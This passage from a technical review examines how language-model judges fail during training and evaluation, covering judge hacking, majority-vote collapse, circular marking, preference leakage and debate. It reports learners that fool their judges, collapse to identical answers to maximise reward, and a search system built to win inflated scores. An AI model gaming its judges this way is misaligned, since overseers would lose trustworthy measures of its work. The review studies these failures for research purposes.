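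The Gemini experiment can't separate these explanations. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the learner hacked it faster. But that change both made the judge less accurate and widened the learner's lead over it.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* compares pairings in which the two explanations predict different results. It measures a judge's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. If $p$ is the learner's accuracy before training, the judge's lead is

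$$\text{lead} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The damage is the rise in the judge's false-positive rate divided by the largest possible rise. If the rate goes from 50% to 75%, the damage is 50%, because the rate rose 25 points out of a possible 50.

| Learner | Judge | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Steps until 50% fooled | Fooled in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
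| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 82% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 41% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 98% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 65% |

In both comparisons, the judge with the higher AUC lasted longer, even though it had the smaller lead over its learner. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B learner than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B learner, but it failed 3.5 times sooner. The last two rows show the same pattern.

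Across all 12 pairings of learner and judge, the final damage had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's accuracy, measured by AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), and −0.30 with the lead (−0.80 to 0.34). The interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. There were only two learners, so the lead is the AUC on another scale minus one of two constants, and both measures put the judges in the same order among pairings with the same learner. The pairings also share judges and learners, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent tests, and the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

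For a given judge, the learner's size had no consistent effect on how quickly the judge was fooled. The larger learner took fewer steps to fool the 7B judge halfway (90 against 192) but more steps to fool the 3B judge halfway (37 against 26).

The experiment also provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the learner, the case that worries Kenton and colleagues. The only judge smaller than its learner, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 58.5% of the problems against the learner's 61%, so it was hardly weaker at the task. It ended up 98% fooled, but the equal-sized judge had already reached 96.5%, which left almost no room for a worse result.

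A judge's size is a poor guide to how well it will resist being fooled. Among judges with seven or eight billion parameters, the 0.5B learner ended up fooling those from the Qwen2.5 family at a rate of 37%, Llama models at 67% and OLMo-2 models at 85%.

### Majority vote as the judge

A model can judge its own solutions by majority vote instead of writing a verdict on each. It answers a question many times, the most frequent answer becomes the label, and every solution that reaches this answer earns a reward of 1. The labels change as the model learns. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, with 32 solutions to each problem.

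The learner trained on each of three collections of problems and was tested on other competition problems. Its peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training, whichever collection it trained on. With two of the collections, it did about as well as a learner trained with the answer key. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 difficult problems, it matched the answer-key learner early in training but reached about 75% of that learner's final performance.

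Accuracy on DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with the answer key kept improving it gradually. At the collapse, agreement among the learner's answers to the same question jumped, because it had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This maximizes the majority-vote reward, since every answer matches the majority. The same happened on the easier MATH collection when training went through the problems more than twice.

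Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid or delay the collapse. Stopping early works but still needs a few labels. The right moment to stop was about the same on every test set, so known answers to 1% of the training problems were enough to find it. Taking the majority votes from the original model and never updating them kept training stable and gave similar accuracy, which suggests that updating the votes during training added risk for little benefit. Training only on the third of the problems with the clearest majorities also delayed the collapse, and it required no answer key.

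Later work found similar collapses in other models. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with other rewards based on a model's own confidence or consistency. With all of them, performance rose and then fell, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on the method's details. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), prolonged training on majority votes made Qwen2.5-1.5B worse at science questions and Llama 3.2 3B worse at mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is specialised in mathematics, remained stable.

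These results may not carry over to judges that write verdicts. He and colleagues also had a model check its own answers on tasks where checking is easier than solving, and the model kept improving without the collapse. They describe that evidence as preliminary.

### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

Majority voting surprisingly works about as well as an answer key, even though the majority is wrong on many questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by the way training batches questions: each step adds up the updates from hundreds of questions and applies the sum to weights they all share. A question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the learner's output on that question in the models where they measured this.

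The effect of the wrong updates therefore depends on how they add up. The sum of 100 updates of length 1 has a length of about 10 if they point in unrelated directions, and 100 if they all point the same way. Updates from correct labels share a direction because they all reward sound reasoning. In the five models that Wilson and colleagues studied, updates from wrong votes were as unrelated to each other as updates from random rewards. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, yet the combined update pushed the learner toward the right answer on 82% of them.

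The researchers also deliberately reversed up to 30% of the correct rewards. Random reversals left the direction of the update intact, but reversals that followed a common rule, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, destroyed it. Majority votes should therefore fail where many questions share one misconception. The near-perfect match with the answer key also applies only to single updates. Over a whole run, the learner trained with the answer key still performed better by the end.

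### Why more questions can lead to collapse

When a learner gives the same answer to every question, its errors share a direction, so something must create that direction during training. More data seems to make such errors more likely. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) reports that He and colleagues found training remained stable with up to 128 problems and consistently ended in reward hacking with 512 or more.

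Ding explains this with a simplified learner that chooses between two answers to each question and takes the majority of three votes. If it gives one answer with probability $p$, the average push toward that answer is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so training moves the learner toward whichever answer is already more likely on each question. Some of the learner's weights affect only one question, while others affect all of them, such as those behind a general tendency to answer with a particular number. With $N$ questions, the weights for any one question receive only $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared weights receive all of it.

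If half of the questions favour each answer, the pushes on the shared weights cancel. A small accidental imbalance will nevertheless grow as long as the questions are undecided, with $p$ between about 21% and 79%. Training on more questions leaves each one undecided for longer, which gives the imbalance more time to take over. Collapse sets in above roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \,\ln\!\big(F^\star / F_0\big)}$$

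questions. Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance, $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared weights affect each answer, $F_0$ is the push at the learner's starting confidence, and $F^\star$ is the largest possible push, about 0.096 at $p = 79\%$. A learner that starts at 60% has $F_0 = 0.048$, and one that starts at 70% has $F_0 = 0.084$. With everything else equal, the more confident learner can train on about five times as many questions before it collapses. Above 79%, it never does in this model. This would explain why the problems with the clearest majorities were safer in the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues.

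Simulations matched the formula. In a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory's predictions ranked the transformer's runs by risk, but they were right about whether a run would collapse no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse.

A small set of questions prevents the learner from settling on the same answer to every question, but it doesn't correct a wrong majority answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME25, a competition with only 30 problems, and almost none of its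 majority answers were right. By the end of training, its answers to the same question nearly always matched, and its accuracy had fallen to zero.

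## What goes wrong when one model supplies the training labels and marks the results?

When Haosen Wang trained a learner with a judge of the same size, the judge came to accept almost every solution while the learner's accuracy fell. Checking against an answer key revealed the failure, but if the judge had also marked the results, the training would have looked successful.

Evaluation is circular when the model that supplied the training labels, or a closely related model, also marks the results. Training pushes the learner toward whatever the judge rewards, which is partly real quality and partly the judge's biases, such as favoring long answers. A higher score from the same judge can't show which of the two the learner has picked up.

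Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this, because the judge has the same biases on new prompts as on old ones. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), one judge scored both the training answers and the answers to held-out questions, and the two scores rose together. That is good evidence that the learner had not just memorised the training prompts. The paper acknowledges that the judge had not yet been compared with people or with other judges.

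The risk is smaller when the judge has a correct answer to compare with. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o both to reward factual answers during training and to mark them on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-4o was given the correct answer each time, which left less room for its own preferences to affect its judgments. A Gemini model marked a second test.

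### AlpacaFarm's two sets of marks

In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues had both simulated annotators and people mark the results. The simulated crowd had 13 annotators, each a different combination of OpenAI model and prompt. The researchers first trained the learner, LLaMA 7B, to imitate 10,000 example answers. The crowd then compared pairs of the learner's answers to another 10,000 prompts, and the researchers flipped 25% of these training labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency. They then trained the learner on the labels, using a reward model and reinforcement learning.

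The same 13 annotators, without the random flips, compared the learner's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 prompts. Crowdworkers made the same comparison.

| Source of training labels | Win rate according to the simulated crowd | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.7% | 44% |
| Simulated crowd | 46.8% | 43% |
| One GPT-4 annotator | – | 50% |
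| People | – | 55% |

Training on the simulated crowd's feedback improved the learner by ten points when the same crowd judged the results, but people saw no improvement. With 805 prompts, each figure in the last column has a standard error of just under two points, so a true gain of ten points is very unlikely. If people's votes are the standard, the learner's answers matched the simulated crowd's preferences more closely after training but were no better.

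The usual check on a judge, how often it agrees with people, would not have predicted this. The simulated crowd agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, and a fourth person agreed with that majority on 66%.

Training on labels from a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator still raised the win rate with human judges to 50%, a gain about half as large as the one from human labels. The result for human labels is circular too, since crowdworkers both supplied the labels and judged the answers. Crowdworkers and simulated annotators both favoured longer answers, and training on either kind of feedback made the answers longer. But AlpacaFarm aimed to imitate people's preferences, and people's votes are the right standard for that.

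### A decline that GPT-4 did not detect

The researchers also tracked win rates as they optimized harder against the reward model. When humans supplied the labels and marked the results, the win rate rose and then fell, even though the reward kept rising. This is overoptimization, a form of reward hacking. The simulated crowd produced the same rise and fall. When GPT-4 supplied the labels and marked the results, the win rate never fell.

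Dubois and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how consistent the labels are. A single GPT-4 verdict differed from the majority of three others about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the simulated crowd with its random flips. Consistent labels are easier for a reward model to learn, so the model trained on GPT-4's labels probably matched GPT-4's preferences closely.

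GPT-4 also marked the results, so the learner could lose marks only where the reward model had copied GPT-4 badly. Any consistent mistake by GPT-4 appeared in both the labels and the marks. The lack of a decline therefore shows that the reward model copied GPT-4 well, but not whether GPT-4's preferences were good.

The random flips made the reward model a worse copy, which was enough to bring the decline back. They did not bring the simulated crowd's tastes any closer to people's, because they left the underlying preferences unchanged. By the earlier formula, flipping a quarter of the labels also removes half of the training signal, which may be one reason people rated the resulting model below the one trained on GPT-4's labels. But the two runs used different annotators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the flips.

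### Ranking methods

AlpacaFarm's designers intended the simulator for comparing training methods, not for producing good models. Researchers would find the best method in simulation, then repeat it with human feedback. The simulator worked well for this purpose. The ranking of methods trained and marked in simulation had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the ranking of the same methods trained and marked by people.

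A ranking of training methods can still hold when one model both labels and marks, because it measures how well each method satisfies the annotator it trains on. Reinforcement learning was the best training method under both the simulated crowd and people, although the model it produced from the simulated crowd's labels was no better than the starting model. The ranking also depended on the noise in the simulated crowd's labels. With GPT-4 as both annotator and marker, reinforcement learning looked much worse than drawing 1,024 answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest reward. People preferred reinforcement learning, by 55.1% to 50.7%.

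The 0.98 correlation makes the simulator look somewhat better than it was. The systems ranged from an untrained LLaMA, with a simulated win rate of 11%, to GPT-4, with 79%, and almost any judge would order those two correctly. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which concerns the evaluation of written reports, repeats an earlier warning that weak systems can inflate such correlations, when the important task is telling the best systems apart. For only the models that the AlpacaFarm researchers trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94. The simulated crowd also put ChatGPT 15 points ahead of the model trained with reinforcement learning, while people put it two points behind.

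This defence applies to comparisons between methods that share a starting model and training data. Dubois and colleagues noticed that their simulated annotators favoured answers from the model they were built on, and controlled for this by giving every method the same data. A public leaderboard lacks this control because its entrants have trained on different data, some of it generated by the judge model.

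### Gains that another judge confirms

A circular evaluation can still give the right answer. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used Llama 3.3 both to guide a search for better prompts and to score the prompts it found. The new method scored 4.68, compared with 4.50 for an older one. Judges from other model families scored the same outputs, and every judge also rated the new method higher.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) found a larger gain with an outside judge. On 12 held-out tasks, the improved prompt raised the score by 0.069 according to judges from the original family and by 0.129 according to Claude Opus 4.8. The original judges were more lenient, so a lenient judge doesn't always inflate the improvement it measures. Both studies changed only a prompt, which probably gives a system less opportunity to fit a judge's preferences than training its weights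 does.

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) entered a system designed to score well with the LLM judge into an evaluation of search engines. The system received inflated scores without producing better search results. Clarke and Dietz also simulated every competitor using the judge to order its final results, and found that this could distort the ranking of the systems.

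### Preference leakage

A model can also pick up a judge's preferences without being trained on the judge's verdicts. Many developers train models to imitate answers written by a stronger model. If the stronger model or a related one later acts as judge, it may favour answers that resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem and distinguished three ways the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training answers. They can be the same model, one can be derived from the other through training, or they can belong to the same family.

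In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from base models because versions with further training might already have been trained on another model's answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained models against each other in pairs.

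Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The preference leakage score for two models can be written as

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-W_{ij}}{W_{ii}+W_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-W_{ji}}{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}\right]$$

Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student's answers over those of Gemini's student 62% of the time, while Gemini picks the GPT-4o student's answers only 38% of the time. The score is then 24%. It would be zero if the two judges gave the same verdicts.

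With Mistral students, the average score over two sets of prompts was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. GPT-4o and Llama could both still be biased, because the measure compares the judges only with each other, and two judges with the same preferences would score zero however biased they were.

The researchers then varied the relationship between writer and judge, using GPT-4o, Gemini and their relatives.

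| Relationship between the writer of the training answers and the judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's answers to other prompts | 22.3% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model imitated the judge, and a new Mistral model then imitated the first. The judge's preferences survived both rounds of training almost undiminished. A developer could therefore train on data from a small open model without knowing that the data reflect a particular judge's preferences. Mixing in answers from people or other models reduced the score in proportion to their share of the data, but the researchers found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

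Leakage was much weaker when the model supplied verdicts instead of answers. The students first imitated answers written by people, then trained with DPO on the model's choices between pairs of answers. Their leakage score was 5.2%. This setup is closer to the way judges train learners, and the result suggests that copying a judge's prose transfers its preferences more effectively than learning from its choices. But the AlpacaFarm result shows that verdicts alone can produce a large false gain, at least when reinforcement learning optimizes strongly for them.

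When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own student's answers, they did no better than guessing. Yet a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the training had left clear traces. Some of these traces were stylistic. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting had almost the same effect. The reductions were smaller for Llama and Gemini. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming.

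These scores measure disagreement between judges, so they can't show which judge is wrong. Li and colleagues therefore also used pairs of answers that people had judged, in which one answer came from a "student" model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 points higher when people had preferred the other answer than when they had preferred the student's. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points, but paraphrasing the answers did not help.

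One remedy is to use a different model for each role. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank children's stories by how well they reflected a given culture. One judge supplied the training labels. A second judge, from a different model family, marked the final results and played no part in training, tuning or choosing which version to keep. According to the second judge, a small model that learned from a larger one ranked the stories substantially better than its teacher. Circular marking could explain that result only if the two judges share the same preferences.

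### When agreement is not confirmation

A second judge adds evidence only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and each of two judges accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. An answer that the first judge accepts has an 80% chance of being right. If the judges' mistakes are independent, an answer that both accept has a 94% chance of being right. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the chance stays at 80%.

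For the reason given with the CAPA measure, the agreement rate can't distinguish these cases. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, look instead for questions that two models both get wrong. Hard questions defeat many models, so they count only the joint failures beyond what difficulty would predict, and they give more weight to easy questions:

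$$\text{BEI}(i,j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,\big(Y_{i,t}Y_{j,t} - p_{i,t}\,p_{j,t}\big)$$

For each of $T$ questions, $Y$ is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds, $p$ is the model's expected failure rate on questions of that difficulty, and $a_t$ is the share of the other models that answer correctly. Suppose 90% of the other models get a question right and the two models each have a 10% chance of failing it. If both fail, the question adds $0.9 \times 0.99$, or 0.89, to the sum. If only 10% of the other models get a question right and the two models each have an 80% chance of failing it, a joint failure adds 0.04. A second measure counts how often two models choose the same wrong option, after allowing for how tempting that option is.

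The researchers examined 18 models and found dependence between models in the same family. They also found it between models from different companies, such as GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the earlier studies of shared errors had.

Three models then judged answers to law and business questions. A judge's acceptances tended to be less reliable for models that had shared its failures on biology and psychology questions. The correlations were 0.51 and 0.52 for the two measures of shared failures, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.06 for a simple correlation between the models' results. On competition mathematics, the two measures gave correlations of 0.44 and 0.46.

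This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured reliability as the share of accepted answers that were right, which depends on how good the judged model is. If a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, then by the earlier filtering formula, about 71% of the answers it accepts will be right for a model that is 60% accurate, and 94% for one that is 90% accurate. A judge that treated every model alike would therefore still seem to give weaker models undeserved approval. The mathematics result also depends on how the questions are weighted, since the first measure's correlation fell to 0.03 when all questions counted equally.

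Correcting for dependence also helped little in practice. Giving more weight to the more accurate of the three judges raised their combined accuracy from 84.7% to 88.1%. Reducing the weight of judges that shared failures with each other or with the model being judged raised it only to 88.2%.

### What a ceiling looks like

A model that becomes better than its judge may get no credit for further progress, and it can even lose points for correct answers, as model B did in the earlier example. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) makes the same point about search engines. Since the official judgments define a perfect score, an engine that copied the judge would outscore one that judged relevance better. Human judgments have the same limit, but it affects only systems that judge relevance better than people do.

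The best documented recent case comes from Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, checked and corrected its problems by hand, then compared its original judge, Omni-Judge, with GPT-5 mini. Where the two judges disagreed, experts found that Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, though this is not its overall error rate. Omni-Judge was already failing to distinguish between models well before scores came close to the benchmark's maximum, so a leaderboard that relied on it could have levelled off while the models were still improving.

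Scores that bunch near the maximum are another sign of a ceiling. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored the same attempts at research-level mathematics from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, but Qwen3-235B's scores clustered near 10. Since the attempts were the same, that ceiling came from the judge.

When a judge gives models nearly identical scores, it is often hard to tell whether the judge or the task is responsible. *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to compare eight models' summaries of contracts. The best and worst models' scores for avoiding invented claims differed by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. On three public collections, every model tested averaged at least 9.97 out of 10. The models may have invented almost nothing, or the judge may have missed what they invented.

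However, another test casts doubt on the judge. When five models had to summarise several related documents in 100 words, their scores for avoiding invented claims fell to between 3.6 and 7.0. Fahimi and colleagues attribute this to the judge counting omitted details as invented claims. Checking summaries against a list of facts and attributes from the source spread the models' scores out again, by 0.32 on one measure. A wider spread doesn't prove that the new ranking is right, and the researchers did not compare it with people's preferences.

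More test questions can't remove a ceiling caused by the judge. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, showed that with one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of the scores approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance due to real differences between the systems, as judges in general score them, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance due to individual judges favouring particular systems. Extra questions average out other kinds of noise but not a judge's favouritism. When six current judges rated answers on a scale, the limit for MT-Bench was 0.798, so about a fifth of the variance in a single judge's scores would come from that judge's favouritism, however many questions were used. The problem grows as systems become more alike. Among ten leading models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2%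 of the variance in scores on three of the four question sets.

Asking judges to compare two answers instead of rating each one raised the limit to 0.986. But this kind of reliability measures whether judges agree, and judges with the same blind spot would agree on the same wrong ranking. Comparisons with a fixed reference model have another limitation. Once every leading model beats the reference nearly every time, the win rates are of little use for telling which is best. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that the strongest and weakest models make poor references for this reason, and that the choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of judge.

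When the models on a leaderboard become stronger than its judge, the maintainers can replace the judge, but old and new scores are then hard to compare. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that changing the judge can change the scores even when the answers stay the same. Newer or larger judges were not reliably better. Moving from a Qwen3 judge with 1.7 billion parameters to one with four billion brought a clear improvement, but further increases in size did not, and neither did moving from one MiniMax release to the next.

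Training a specialised judge only postpones the problem. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most judges trained on today's answers struggle to judge answers from stronger, later models. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that a leaderboard needs at least one component that doesn't depend on a judge, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the models have changed or the judge has. It gives the example of Gaia2, a test of AI agents that checks their actions against solutions annotated by people. Gaia2's checker agreed closely with the labels on 450 hand-labelled attempts, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct.

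## What can make a judge more accurate than it is alone?

Gaia2's checker is accurate because people had already worked out what a correct solution looks like. A developer can similarly help other judges by showing them a correct answer or the documents an answer should rest on, having other models criticise or vote on the answer being judged, or training the judges on tasks with known results. When the judge is no stronger than the learner, this help has to add something that the judge lacks or would otherwise fail to use.

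### Reference answers

A reference answer is a correct answer placed in the judge's prompt. Sun and colleagues found that adding one raised every judge they tested to roughly 95% accuracy. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) asked whether a judge could write its own reference answers. They corrected the faulty reference answers in MT-Bench, and experts wrote 160 new questions and answers on business and finance. People then marked 1,200 answers from language models as right or wrong.

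Judges marked single answers in one test and compared pairs of answers in another. The table covers the test in which judges generally agreed more with people. An agreement score of 0 means chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
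| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Giving a judge its own answer as a reference helped on questions it could already answer. On questions it couldn't answer, its own answer made no difference or made it worse, so a judge can't supply the references it most needs. A human-written reference brought agreement on those questions close to the level on questions the judge could answer.

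The gain from human-written references is probably somewhat inflated, because the annotators marked answers against those same references and were told to treat them as correct even if they spotted a mistake. GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct worked about as well as human-written references, so an expert can check a model's answer instead of writing one, at least where some model gets the question right.

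References take expert time to write or check, but each one can help judge any number of answers to the same question, whereas an expert's label covers only one answer. References therefore make better use of expert time in training, where a learner may answer each question dozens of times.

A slightly wrong reference can do more harm than no reference or a completely unrelated one, because judges reject right answers that contradict it. GPT-4o sometimes caught the error, as when it pointed out that a reference had confused annuities with retirement accounts and accepted the correct answer. Judges also showed self-preference, accepting more wrong answers when the answers were their own. A human-written reference reduced this self-preference, but using the judge's own answer as the reference made it stronger than it was with no reference.

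### The material behind an answer

Many tasks have no single correct answer, but the answer still has to be consistent with given material, such as an article or a set of instructions. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how much seeing that material helps a judge. In one of their examples, someone wanted to know how much people pay on average to build another storey onto their home. The system found three relevant passages but answered that they did not contain enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

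The researchers measured the effect with three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The judges had to find the faulty claims in a collection meant to be checked against documents. Each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty claims it flagged and the share of sound claims it left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The documents raised scores by about 0.2, while the choice of judge changed them by about 0.02.

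This helps judges of equal strength, because the information they are given can matter far more than their capability. However, comparing a claim with a text is an easy kind of checking. In competition mathematics, the judge usually has the whole problem already, so there is no further source to show it.

Source material takes little work to supply when the system being judged has already retrieved it, and the judge doesn't need all of it. A judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. But providing a plausible but unrelated document raised the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

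Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. Giving the judge a news article raised its precision, the share of the errors it reported that were real. Adding a good summary of the article as a reference removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped, as Krumdick and colleagues also found.

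Kumar and colleagues also had a system revise its answers after reading a judge's feedback. On a test of instruction following, the original answers met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that had not seen the task, the revised answers met only 70%, and further rounds lowered the score again. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements lowered it almost as much. When the researchers told the system to revise without giving it feedback, it met 87%, and when they gave it an exact list of its failures, it met 90%. The experiment did not change the system's weights, but it shows that feedback from a badly informed judge can be worse than no feedback.

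### Critics

When there is no reference or source, another model can look for faults and report them to the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model, the debater, solved a problem and argued for its solution. The same model, acting separately as critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker judge read both arguments and decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge read only the argument for the solution.

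The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from critic (points) | Judge checks, without critic | Judge checks, with critic |
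|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, although a simpler judge prompt halved the first gain to 7.3 points. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's assessment.

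Most of the benefit came from rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. In the earlier filtering example, cutting the false-positive rate from 50% to 40% would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 71% to 75%.

A single critique was enough to improve the judge's accuracy. Letting the two sides reply to each other changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings and didn't improve accuracy further, so the method needs only about one extra model response per answer. On the programming problems, a second argument for the solution didn't help the judge as much as a critique did, so the gain did not come just from giving the judge more to read.

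These results suggest that a critic will add little if it is a copy of the judge and has seen the same material. In the successful pairings, the critic's help brought the judge's accuracy to within three points of the critic's, but a copy of the judge starts out no more accurate than the judge. Five pairings are too few to be sure, though. The critic's lack of an advantage also coincided with the judge's failure to check, so the experiment can't show which prevented the gain.

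A critic could help a judge that solves just as many problems, because skill at solving problems doesn't always match skill at spotting wrong solutions. In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic solved clearly more problems than the judge but was no better at spotting wrong solutions. Sun and colleagues also found large differences in judging among models of the same size. A helpful critic could therefore come from another model family, or have an advantage the judge lacks, such as a tool for running code.

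If the critic is the better judge and has no stake in the outcome, its verdicts can be used directly. In training, however, the most capable critic available is often the learner itself, which can earn more reward by misleading the judge.

### Debate during training

Kenton and colleagues used the learner as its own critic. Their learner, a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, overtook its frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and learned to fool it. In the debate version, the learner trains in two roles:

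1. As generator, it writes a solution to a mathematics problem.
2. As critic, it reads a solution and writes a short argument against it.
3. The judge reads both and gives eight separate verdicts.
4. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight favour the solution, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The learner therefore earns a reward for exposing the tricks it learned as a generator. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

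They measured reward hacking by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the ground truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

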